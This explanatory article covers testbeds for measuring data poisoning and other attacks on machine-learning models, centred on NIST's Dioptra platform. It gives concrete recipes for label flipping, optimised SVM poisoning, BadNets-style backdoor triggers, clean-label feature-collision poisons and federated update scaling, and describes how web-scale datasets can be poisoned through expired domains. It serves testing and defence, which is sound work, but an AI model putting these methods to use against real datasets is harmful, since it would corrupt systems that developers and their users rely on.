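# Testbeds for measuring data poisoning and red-teaming machine-learning models

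## What a poisoning testbed is for

A poisoning testbed is shared software in which people deliberately corrupt a machine-learning model's training data, train the model on it, and measure how much worse the model behaves. Most testbeds also run other attacks and let users switch defences on and off to see which help. The best-known public example is Dioptra, a free, open-source platform from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to SC Media, NIST first built it to measure attacks on image classifiers.

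### How bad data changes a model

An image classifier starts out as a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which at first have arbitrary values. To set them, developers assemble examples that pair an input with the right answer: a photograph of a road sign, say, with the label "stop". A training algorithm runs each photograph through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error, which practitioners call the loss. For n examples with inputs x₁ … xₙ and labels y₁ … yₙ, training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

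(1/n) · [ ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Here f_θ(x) is the model's output for the input x, and ℓ is the penalty for the gap between that output and the label.

The formula measures error only against the labels, not against the actual road signs, so a person who can alter some terms of the sum can also alter which parameters come out best. NIST's 2024 news release *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* gives the example of an adversary who introduces data that makes a model misidentify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The training algorithm still works as designed in such a case, because it fits wrong labels as readily as right ones. The size of the error depends on how many wrong examples there are, how similar they are to one another, and how many correct examples counteract them.

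Data poisoning is changing or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The poison budget is the amount of data the attacker may alter, given as a share of the training set or as a number of examples.

Developers check a finished model on test data, which they kept out of training. The model's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked test inputs it gets right. A poisoned model that misreads every stop sign will do badly on this check, provided nobody has tampered with the test data too. But if the model misreads only stop signs with a small yellow sticker, and no test photograph shows one, clean accuracy can stay the same and the developer has no reason to look further.

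### What the attacker wants

NIST's current classification of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts them by the property of the system that the attacker violates. An availability breakdown makes the system unusable for other people, an integrity violation makes it produce the outputs the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its data. Attackers poison predictive models, which classify or forecast, to violate availability or integrity.

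Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. Early cases came from computer security. In 2008 work recounted by Vassilev and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam emails containing long sequences of words typical of legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails flagged more legitimate mail as spam, and an owner will turn off a filter that does this often enough. In the crudest version, label flipping, the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels. This needs no knowledge of the model but may need a large share of the data. Availability poisoning is the easiest kind to notice because ordinary performance figures drop sharply.

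Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance and leaves most of its behaviour unchanged. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by inserting several examples that resemble the chosen input, all with the wrong label. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the harder clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example still looks correctly labelled to a person. This restriction is realistic in malware detection, for instance, where anybody can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but the label comes from antivirus signatures or some other outside method.

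A backdoor is a behaviour that is planted by poisoning or by tampering with training and appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an image patch or a phrase. In the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as physical triggers for a poisoned face-recognition system. A backdoor attacker has to poison the training data and later present the trigger to the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the model's input.

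Testers looking for backdoors need to measure the attack success rate as well as clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's intended output. A backdoor attacker wants both figures to be high.

### What the attacker controls and knows

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models. One of them, the label limit, is really a restriction.

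| Capability | What it means | Attacks that involve it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies training examples | All data poisoning |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples | Clean-label attacks |
| Testing data control | The attacker changes inputs to the finished model | Evasion; presenting a backdoor's trigger |
| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Model poisoning |
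| Source code control | The attacker alters the learning code or a library it relies on | Backdoors, especially where an outside firm does the training |
| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and reads the outputs | Black-box evasion; many privacy attacks |

In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model directly instead of through its training data. It is most common in federated learning, where many participants train on their own machines and send model updates to a central server, and in supply-chain attacks, where a supplier of model components inserts malicious code. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data, which is a realistic assumption because developers of large models gather much of their data from the public internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets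 used for training.

The attacker's knowledge is a separate factor. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most query the model, as any customer might. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or the model but not its training data. Black-box attacks are the most practical in real-world conditions, but testers also run white-box attacks to measure how the system performs in the worst case, since a model that withstands a poorly informed attacker may still fail against a better informed one. The worst case includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs knowing what defence is in place.

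A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the road-sign classifier, the attacker might want stop signs with a yellow sticker to be read as speed-limit signs, know the architecture, and be able to add up to 1% of the training images with any labels and put stickers on real signs. Changing any of these assumptions changes the experiment. An attacker who cannot set labels usually needs more poisoned images, and the backdoor may never activate if the attacker cannot reach real signs. A claim that a model is "robust to poisoning" therefore means very little without a threat model.

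### Attacks on a finished model

Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and oracle attacks do not interfere with it. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues report that Eykholt and colleagues did this to a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. To a passenger, an evasion attack on a stop sign and a backdoor in the classifier could look identical, since in both cases the sign has a sticker on it and the car does not stop. But the causes differ, and so do the remedies. Cleaning the data before training can prevent a backdoor, but it does not help against stickers that exploit a weakness in a model trained on sound data.

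In an oracle attack, the attacker queries a model to learn about its training data or parameters. The term comes from an earlier NIST draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes several forms. Extraction recovers the model's parameters or structure from its predictions. Inversion reconstructs training data, which may include personal information. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set, which works because a model tends to be more confident about examples it was trained on. The 2025 taxonomy classifies these as privacy attacks.

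Attackers can also combine these categories. An attacker can use the answers from an oracle attack to train a substitute model that behaves much like the target, design an evasion attack using full knowledge of the substitute, and then use the same altered inputs against the target. This often succeeds because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others. This is a good practical reason for a poisoning testbed to run the other attacks too, because a developer who tests only for poisoning learns about only one route into the system.

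### Why researchers wanted a shared platform

By the time NIST took up the subject, there were many attacks and defences, but they were hard to compare. NIST writes in *Motivation*, the page of Dioptra's documentation on why the platform exists, that researchers had mostly evaluated techniques "within a narrow range of conditions". One paper might show a backdoor succeeding when 1% of a set of small photographs is poisoned, and another might show a defence stopping a backdoor when 10% of a set of traffic signs is poisoned. Both results may be correct, but a reader can't tell from them whether the defence would stop the attack, because the dataset, the poisoning budget, the model and probably the trigger all differ, and any of these can change the result.

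Testing every attack against every defence, on every model architecture and dataset, leads to what NIST calls a "combinatorial explosion". Ten attacks, ten defences, five architectures and five datasets make 2,500 combinations, before anyone varies the poison budget or repeats runs to average out chance. Each new corruption of the data also requires training a model again, whereas an evasion attack can reuse a trained one. Few research groups will write the code for all this themselves. A shared platform lets them change one part while holding the others fixed, and it keeps a record that another group can use to repeat the run.

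People use "testbed" loosely, but a testbed differs from a benchmark and from red-teaming. A testbed is software and infrastructure for running different combinations of attacks, defences, models and datasets under the same conditions. Its users choose what to measure, typically how much an attack harms a model and how adding a defence changes that harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, attacks and scoring rules, used to compare methods and find which does best on those terms. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and search for failures nobody had anticipated, instead of running a fixed list of attacks.

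One piece of software can serve all of these purposes. The download page for NIST's *Dioptra* lists research, shared challenges and red-teaming among its intended uses, along with testing by a model's developer, a buyer or an auditor (first-, second- and third-party testing). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a separate NIST programme, AITE, which offers a "sequestered testbed environment" where volunteers have their models assessed on data they have not seen. Despite the word "testbed", AITE is closer to a benchmark in the vocabulary above, since the organisers fix the tasks and participants bring only a model. Its first tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

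### Where Dioptra came from

This line of work starts with NIST's 2019 draft, IR 8269. Tabassi and colleagues organised the field into attacks, defences and consequences. They treated consequences separately because the harm from an attack depends on the defence it meets as well as on the attacker's intentions. They did not try to quantify any of this, which left a gap for a measuring tool, and NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence set out to build one. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 in favour of the AI 100-2 series, whose 2025 edition supplies most of the definitions given here.

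Dioptra's first documentation, *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021), predates the public launch and already describes a modular design with interchangeable datasets, models, attacks and defences. In 2022 the centre showed a first version to a federal advisory board on information security and privacy. Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* reports NIST's accompanying advice to state assumptions about the threat and the deployment, work out which attacks are relevant, and only then build experiments and choose metrics. NIST also suggested asking whether the product needed machine learning at all.

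A legal mandate came later, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, called in section 4.1 for "the availability of testing environments, such as testbeds" (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report their red-team results to the government, with NIST to write the guidance for such tests. NIST released Dioptra 1.0.0 on July 26, 2024, the order's 270-day mark, and presented it as its response to section 4.1 and as a way to help check developers' claims. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that the software had been in pre-release until that day, and that the new version added a web interface, user authentication and tracking of every element of an experiment. The project was at least three years old by then, so the order can explain the release date and some of the attention the release got, but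 it can hardly explain where the idea came from.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. The revocation ended the instruction to NIST, but Dioptra stayed public and NIST kept working on it. As of 2026, the software is at release 1.1.0, "with on-going improvements and development" in NIST's words, and its documentation now follows the 2025 taxonomy. Using Dioptra was voluntary under the order and still is, so buyers can't assume that a seller has run it.

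## How poisoned data and other attacks are simulated

Some methods of making poisoned data take a few lines of code, while others require solving an optimisation problem that is harder than training the model. Many worked examples use MNIST, a public set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because an ordinary computer can train a model on it in minutes.

### Flipping labels

The simplest poisoning attack changes some of the images' labels but not the images themselves. *Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for the Python attack library SecML-Torch, starts with 10,000 MNIST images and swaps the labels 0 and 1 on a random half of the images in each of those two classes. It then trains a small neural network for one pass through the altered data. The trained network classifies 89% of the 0s in the test set as 1s, but only 8% of the 1s as 0s.

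The lopsided result probably comes from the set-up. With half the labels in each class flipped, each digit appears with both labels equally often. The data therefore don't favor the right answer, and accidents such as the order of the images can determine the outcome.

The tutorial's comparison is flawed because the "normal" model, the intended clean baseline, is trained on data left over from the previous exercise, in which a fifth of the images carry a backdoor patch and the label 1. This would explain why the poisoned model has a higher overall accuracy (81.6%) than the "normal" one (72.4%).

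Flipping labels at random can do far less damage than flipping the most damaging set of labels, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning. But finding that set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for large datasets, so attackers use approximations.

### Optimising the poison

In optimised poisoning, the attacker alters the image as well as the label, and searches for the version that does the most harm once a model has trained on it. Cinà and colleagues write this as a two-level (bilevel) problem. In slightly simplified notation:

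choose P to maximise L(V, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises ℒ(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the clean training data, P is the poison, and ℒ is the training loss. The second line describes ordinary training on the combined data, which produces the parameters θ*. The first line describes the attacker's problem, which is to find the poison that gives the trained model the highest loss L on V, a set of clean examples. The problem is hard to solve because the developer is trying to lower the model's loss while the attacker is trying to raise it.

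V is a validation set that the attacker collects to optimise the poison. It should be separate from the test set, because a real attacker rarely has the developer's test examples. Optimising the poison on the test set would fit it to those particular examples and overstate how well the attack works.

To improve a poison image, the attacker has to know how a small change to it would affect the trained model. Training a new model for every possible change would take far too long. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a shortcut for one kind of classifier. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled −1 and +1, with a boundary that keeps as far as possible from the examples on either side. Its output for an input x is

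f(x) = α₁y₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙyₙK(xₙ, x) + b

and the sign of f(x) gives the class. K measures how similar two images are, b is a constant, and αⱼ is the weight of training example j. Examples well on the correct side of the boundary have zero weight, so the position of the boundary depends only on the others, the support vectors.

Some support vectors lie exactly at the edge of the gap between the classes, where yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1. Biggio and colleagues move the poison by a tiny amount and require these equations to keep holding. This gives a set of linear equations for the changes in the weights and in b, which determine how the boundary moves. They can then calculate the gradient, the direction in which moving the poison raises the validation loss fastest. The loss is the sum of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) over the validation images, so only images on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it contribute.

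The attack then runs as follows:

1. Copy an example from the class under attack and flip its label.
2. Add it to the training data and solve the SVM again.
3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poison's pixels.
4. Move the poison a small, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising noticeably.

The steps have to be small because the equations fail once an example becomes or stops being a support vector. The search finds an effective poison, but not necessarily the most harmful one. In the digit experiments, the poison gradually comes to resemble the class named on its false label. For example, the lower part of a 7 labelled "1" straightens until it looks like a 1. In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show, which used 100 training images, one such point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

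*secml* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2019) presents a Python library that includes poisoning attacks on SVMs. The library's tutorial *Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on MNIST dataset* trains an SVM on 100 images to tell 5s from 9s. The SVM classifies 93.60% of 500 test images correctly. The attack code then generates poison points using 500 validation images, adds them to the training data and retrains the SVM. Accuracy on the same test images falls to 45.40%, slightly worse than random guessing.

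It isn't clear how much poison this took, because the tutorial's text gives 50 poison points but the code sets the number to 10. The printed accuracies presumably come from the code as it stands, in which case poison made up 10 of the 110 training examples, or 9%. With 50 points, it would have been a third. Anyone quoting the result for a particular poison budget should rerun the code first.

The experiment also favours the attacker. The attack has full access to the SVM and its training data, a poison image can take any pixel values between black and white, and nobody checks whether an image labelled "9" looks like a 9. It is a worst case for a small model with very little data, and a large neural network may behave quite differently. (Readers who want to write their own version should also be careful with SecML's *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, which gives the two-level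 formula but swaps the names of the training and validation data in the explanation.)

Neural networks have no equally convenient equations. Their parameters come from thousands of small updates, and the attacker has to trace the influence of a poison image back through all of them. Cinà and colleagues describe ways to reduce the computation, such as training a second model to generate the poison. In 2022 they still considered it an open question whether anyone could seriously degrade a deep network's overall accuracy this way under practical conditions.

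### Planting a backdoor

Backdoors are much easier to make, since the attacker can choose any trigger and needn't optimise anything. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, patched and relabelled copies of a random share of the training images, then trained the model on both the originals and the copies. For MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner. They first checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, because otherwise an ordinary digit could have set off the backdoor.

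In one version of the attack, a 7 with a patch added is labeled 8, while an unpatched 7 keeps the label 7. Only the patch distinguishes the two, so the training algorithm lowers the loss by making the model's output depend on it. When Gu and colleagues examined the trained digit models, they found first-layer filters that appeared to respond specifically to the patch.

They repeated the procedure with a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The dataset recorded each sign's position in the image but not its angle, so they could scale the trigger to the sign but couldn't tilt it to match. The backdoor also worked at least once outside the dataset. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

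Gu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker, an outside firm that trains the model for a customer. The firm controls the whole training procedure and only has to return a model that passes the customer's accuracy check. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change training settings, such as the step size, to make the model fit the poisoned data. A tester who changes only the data simulates a weaker attacker, who can't adjust the developer's settings to suit the backdoor.

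The meaning of a poison budget also depends on whether poisoned images are added to the training set or replace clean ones. Gu and colleagues kept the original images and added patched copies, whereas the code in SecML-Torch patches and relabels images in place. If an attacker poisons a tenth of 10,000 images, adding copies increases the training set to 11,000 images, about 9% of them poisoned. Replacing the originals keeps the total at 10,000, with 10% poisoned and 1,000 fewer clean examples.

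Later researchers made triggers harder to spot. Cinà and colleagues describe faint patterns blended into the whole image, slight warping, and reflections like those from a window. The procedure is otherwise similar, although some of these attacks leave the labels unchanged.

### Poisoning with correct labels

A person checking the training set could notice a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed a clean-label attack that avoids this problem. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of an aeroplane as a frog. This photograph is the target, t, and the attacker never changes it. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a frog, the base b, and looks for a poison image p:

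p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

In this formula, f(x) is the image's features, the numbers that the network computes in its second-to-last layer and that the last layer uses to pick a class. The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the aeroplane. When it is small, the network processes the poison almost as if it were the aeroplane. The second term is the squared difference between the pixels of x and those of the frog. When it is small, a person still sees a frog and labels the image "frog". The number β balances the two terms. If β is too large, the features stay too close to a frog's, and if it is too small, the picture starts to look tampered with.

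To solve this, Shafahi and colleagues start with the frog image and alternate between two steps. First, they adjust the pixels to bring the image's features closer to the aeroplane's. Then they replace the image with a weighted average of itself and the original frog image, which undoes some of the visible change. After many rounds, they add the result to the training data.

When the developer trains the last layer, the algorithm has to place the poison on the frog side of the boundary because it is labelled "frog". The aeroplane has nearly the same features, so it tends to fall on that side too. The model then misclassifies the unaltered aeroplane photograph without a trigger, and its accuracy on other images hardly changes.

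The attack works best when the developer takes an existing network and retrains only the last layer, since the features then stay fixed. The attacker needs to know this network but doesn't need the rest of the training data. In an experiment with dogs and fish, a single poison image was enough. But the conditions favoured the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 weights and there were only 1,801 training images, so the layer could fit every image, including the poison.

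Retraining all the layers made the attack much harder. The network adjusted its early layers until the poison had the features of a frog again, while the target's features stayed close to those of aeroplanes. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poison images and further changes to the method, and the attack still often failed.

How clean these images are is also debatable. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated the attack in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021) and got a "cat" that nobody would recognise as one. The second term in the formula penalises large changes but does not rule them out. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore strictly limited the change in each pixel value to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and every attack they tested became less effective. A tester who uses the original formula should look at the poison images before calling the attack clean-label.

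### Where poison enters federated learning

In federated learning, a malicious participant can poison its own data with any of the recipes above and train on it normally, or it can alter the model update it sends to the central server. If the server averages the updates of 100 participants, each update normally has a weight of 1%, but a malicious participant can multiply its update by 100 to cancel out the averaging, unless the server limits the size of updates.

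Testers can simulate training with malicious participants on one machine by dividing a dataset among simulated participants and letting the attacker control some of them. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks on overall accuracy usually require control of a large percentage of participants, and that most backdoors disappear from the model if the malicious participants do not contribute regularly.

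### Attacks that leave training alone

The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a common first test for evasion attacks. It changes an input x with the correct label y as follows:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x), y))

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the model's parameters. The attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how the loss would change with each pixel. The attacker then changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, brightening or darkening it, whichever would raise the loss. For small ε, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changes that are individually too small to notice can add up to a large effect.

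Stronger attacks take many small steps and keep the total change within a limit. SecML's tutorial includes one such attack on the unpoisoned SVM from the poisoning example. The SVM classifies all 25 chosen test images correctly before the attack and 5 afterwards.

An adversarial patch covers only a small part of the image but can change that part completely. The attacker looks for the patch p that maximises the average of

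log Pr(c | A(p, x, t))

where c is the class the attacker wants and A(p, x, t) is the image x with the patch applied at the position, size and angle t. Averaging over many images and placements produces a patch that works in most of them. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, can choose the trigger freely and, as Gu and colleagues point out, can therefore pick something less noticeable.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a simple and widely used method of membership inference, which calculates the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below the average for training examples. A tester can score this method on equal numbers of training records and records the model has never seen, so that random guessing is right half the time. A more elaborate method trains many "shadow models" for the same task, each on different data. Since the attacker knows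 what data went into each shadow model, they can train a classifier to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't.

### The cost of retraining

The attacks differ greatly in how much training they require. In the table below, a condition is one combination of settings, such as a particular trigger and poison budget.

| Attack | Training needed for each new condition |
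|---|---|
| Label flipping or a BadNets backdoor | One full run on the poisoned data |
| Optimised poisoning of an SVM | A new solution after every step of the search |
| Feature collision against the last layer | A short run that retrains the last layer |
| Feature collision against all layers | A run that retrains the whole network |
| Fast gradient sign method or adversarial patch | None |
| Membership inference from the loss | None |
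| Membership inference with shadow models | None for the target, but up to thousands of shadow models |

Comparing four triggers at five poison budgets, with ten runs of each combination to average out chance, takes 200 training runs, plus ten for the clean baseline. Comparing four evasion attacks at five strengths takes only ten training runs, because the same clean models can be used for every attack. The difference matters even more for language models and large image models, where a single training run can be expensive.

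Many poisoning experiments use small datasets and small networks to keep runtimes short. Shafahi and colleagues scaled down their network for this reason in the experiments that trained all layers. Retraining only the last layer also saves a lot of time, but feature collision works best in that setting. A tester who chooses it only to save time may overestimate the danger to a developer who trains the whole network.

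### Getting poison into a real dataset

A simulation usually assumes the attacker can already edit the training data. In practice, gaining that access may be the hardest part, and the difficulty depends on how the developer obtains the data and the model. A firm that trains a model for a customer can change anything it likes. If the developer downloads a pre-trained model, the attacker can try to replace the download, and Gu and colleagues found that people often obtained such models in ways that would allow this. If the developer collects data from the web, the attacker has to get poisoned examples into the collection.

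For a long time, researchers mostly assumed that attackers could get poisoned data into training sets. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some large image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain name in the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such datasets, for $60. They also described an attack on Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots that developers use for training. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can edit the article just beforehand, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later.

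In a dataset of 400 million images, 0.01% is still 40,000 images, but that share is about a thousandth of the one in the digit experiments above. An attacker using this route would not be able to poison 10% of the training data, but might be able to plant a few dozen examples. Testers can use a simulation to find out how much poisoned data an attack needs, then assess separately whether anyone could plant that much.

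The assumption that an attacker controls the labels also needs scrutiny. *BadPatches* (2025), on backdoors in image models, assumes that an attacker who contributes to a web-scraped dataset can change both the images and their labels. This is plausible if contributors supply their own labels, but less so if the developer labels the images after collecting them. Somebody who buys an expired domain can replace the images hosted there but not their captions, which are already in the dataset's published list.

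Real attacks have also differed from most simulations, which poison a fixed dataset and train on it once. Vassilev and colleagues describe attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, and an incident in which someone caused VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting many similar samples of it. In both cases, the attackers acted after the system was in use and relied on it to keep learning from new data. Simulations that train only once don't capture repeated attempts or any corrections the developer makes between them.

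Attackers may also use cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of solving an optimisation problem. A model's resistance to the fast gradient sign method may be a poor guide to its resistance to attacks like these.

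### Attack libraries

Testers rarely need to program the standard attacks themselves. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation, provides evasion, poisoning, model extraction and membership inference attacks, along with defences. It works with several common machine-learning frameworks, so a tester can often apply it to an existing model.

SecML-Torch is built around one framework, PyTorch. It simulates poisoning with dataset wrappers. The tester writes a function that adds a trigger or changes a label, and chooses which examples, or how many, to alter. The wrapper applies the function, and the tester trains the model on the altered data with ordinary training code. This is a convenient way to run label flipping and BadNets-style backdoors.

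The SVM attack in the 5-versus-9 example comes from the older SecML library. According to *ML 108*, a course page on samsclass.info, this library has not been updated since 2023 and no longer works in Google Colab, an online service for running Python code, so students have to use a virtual machine with older software. A course page is weak evidence about how well a library is maintained, but anyone repeating the experiment may run into compatibility problems.

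Testers who use a library must also keep track of the experiment themselves. In SecML-Torch's backdoor exercise, the poisoned share is 10% in the text but 20% in the code. The SecML example has the same kind of discrepancy, with 10 or 50 poison points. Such discrepancies can easily arise when people change a number in the code and forget to update their notes. With hundreds of training runs, testers need software that records each run's settings automatically.

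## How a test platform runs an experiment

Dioptra, NIST's test platform, can record a run's settings automatically because testers must declare them before the run starts. They divide the experiment into Python functions, name the settings that may change, and specify which functions use the output of others. Dioptra then works out a suitable order, runs the functions, and stores the settings, code versions and results together.

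### The parts of an experiment

The definitions in this table follow NIST's *Dioptra Components*. The examples come from an imaginary test of a road-sign classifier.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function task | A Python function that the tester has registered with Dioptra | A function that puts yellow stickers on some images and changes their labels |
| Plugin | A collection of Python files containing tasks | All of the tester's poisoning functions |
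| Parameter type | A name for the kind of value that a task accepts or returns | "number", for the share of poisoned images |
| Task graph | The steps of a workflow and the source of each step's inputs | Load, poison, train |
| Entrypoint | A reusable workflow, made up of a task graph and everything it needs to run | "Train a poisoned classifier" |
| Job | One run of an entrypoint with particular settings | Training with 1% poison and the ResNet50 architecture |
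| Experiment | A container for entrypoints and their jobs | All the work on road-sign backdoors |
| Queue | A waiting line of jobs for one kind of worker | Jobs that need PyTorch |
| Worker | The software environment that carries out jobs | PyTorch on a machine with a graphics processor |
| Artifact | An output that a job has saved to disk | The trained classifier |
| Snapshot | One version of a component at a point in time | The poisoning code as it stood when the job ran |

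An "experiment" here can include several jobs, which is broader than the usual meaning. For example, a tester who trains the same classifier at five poison budgets runs at least five jobs, but they can all belong to one experiment. Plugins can import existing Python packages, so a tester can write a short function that calls an attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox instead of reprogramming it.

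Testers write the task graph in YAML, a text format that shows structure by indentation. They can list the steps in any order, because Dioptra works out a running order from the steps' inputs. The sample graph in NIST's *Task Graph* lists the prediction step before the step that trains the defended model, but Dioptra runs the training first because the predictions require that model.

This method fails when one step affects another without passing it any data. Training a neural network uses random numbers, for example to set the initial parameters, and a seed fixes their sequence so that a later run can repeat it. The step that sets the seed may produce no output that the training step uses, so Dioptra cannot detect that training should wait for it. NIST's sample graph therefore lists the seed step as an explicit dependency of the training step. If a tester leaves out that line, training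 may start before the seed takes effect, and two jobs with the same recorded seed may give different results.

A task graph also cannot contain loops. The support vector machine attack by Biggio and colleagues retrains the model after every small change to the poison, so a tester would have to put the whole search inside one function task, which Dioptra can run as a single step. To try another training method in the search, the tester would have to edit the function, unless its author had made the method a setting.

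### What happens when a tester starts a job

A tester can start a job from a web page or a Python program. Both send the request to Dioptra's central interface, which puts the job in a queue. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, a pool of workers monitors the queue. Each worker is a Docker container, which packages a program with the other software it needs. A worker takes the job, runs its tasks in order, records the metrics and sends any artifacts to storage.

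The queue makes sure a job reaches a worker with the right software. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* lists two workers that Dioptra sets up by default, one with PyTorch and one with TensorFlow, another neural-network framework. Both use only a computer's ordinary processor. Testers can add workers that use graphics processors (GPUs), which train neural networks much faster, and can build workers for other software.

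Because the platform's parts communicate over a network, the web page can run on an office computer while the workers run on faster machines elsewhere. All the parts can also run on one laptop, although NIST warns of "strong computational constraints" in that case. A laptop is powerful enough for learning the platform or poisoning a small digit classifier, but not for a large study.

### A poisoning experiment, step by step

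The following experiment is hypothetical and has no results. A tester has 10,000 photographs of road signs for training and another 2,000 for testing, 200 of which show stop signs. The attacker wants the classifier to label a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign.

The tester writes the functions, registers them in a plugin and creates an entrypoint for training. Its task graph could look like this:

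```
rng:
  set_seed:
    seed: $seed
clean_signs:
  load_training_signs:
    folder: $training_folder
poisoned_signs:
  poison_signs:
    images: $clean_signs
    share: $share
  dependencies: [rng]
model:
  train_classifier:
    images: $poisoned_signs
    architecture: $architecture
  dependencies: [rng]
```

Each unindented line names a step. The line below it names the task, and the lines below that give the task's inputs. A dollar sign marks either a setting that the tester chooses for each job, such as `$share`, or the output of another step, such as `$clean_signs`.

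`poison_signs` picks some photographs of stop signs, adds a yellow sticker to each and changes the label to "speed limit". With a share of 0.01, it alters 100 of the 10,000 photographs. A separate part of the entrypoint makes Dioptra save the trained model as an artifact.

The tester then creates another entrypoint, for testing, which takes a saved model as an input. It does the following:

1. Load the 2,000 test photographs, which contain no poison.
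2. Run the model on them and calculate its clean accuracy.
3. Copy the 200 photographs of stop signs and add a yellow sticker to each copy.
4. Run the model on the copies and calculate the share that it reads as speed-limit signs, which is the attack success rate.
5. Log both figures as metrics of the job.

The tester first trains and tests a model with `share` set to 0, as a clean baseline. The tester then repeats both jobs with `share` set to 0.01 and every other setting unchanged, and might repeat them again at 0.02. Since training and testing are separate entrypoints, the tester can later try a smaller sticker or a different colour on the saved models without training them again.

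Changing one setting in the form can change more than one thing in the experiment. If `poison_signs` draws a new random selection for each job, the 200 photographs poisoned at 2% may include few of the 100 poisoned at 1%, so the jobs differ in which photographs they poison as well as how many. To avoid this, the tester can shuffle the stop signs once with a fixed seed, then poison the first 100 for one job and the first 200 for the other. Selecting more photographs may also use more random numbers, which would give the model different initial parameters. Resetting the seed just before training prevents this.

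The stickers can cause a more serious error. In the testing entrypoint, the same photographs go to the step that measures clean accuracy and to the step that adds stickers. If the sticker step runs first and adds stickers to the originals instead of copies, the "clean" photographs will have stickers too. Clean accuracy will then fall, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the poison damaged the model.

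According to NIST's *Declarative Experiment Description*, Dioptra assumes that tasks never alter their inputs, but it cannot enforce this on ordinary Python functions. Code from other libraries may break the rule. For example, a function in the SecML-Torch tutorial writes a white patch directly into the image it receives. This does no harm if the program loads a fresh copy of the image each time, but a tester who moves the function into Dioptra should make it copy the image first.

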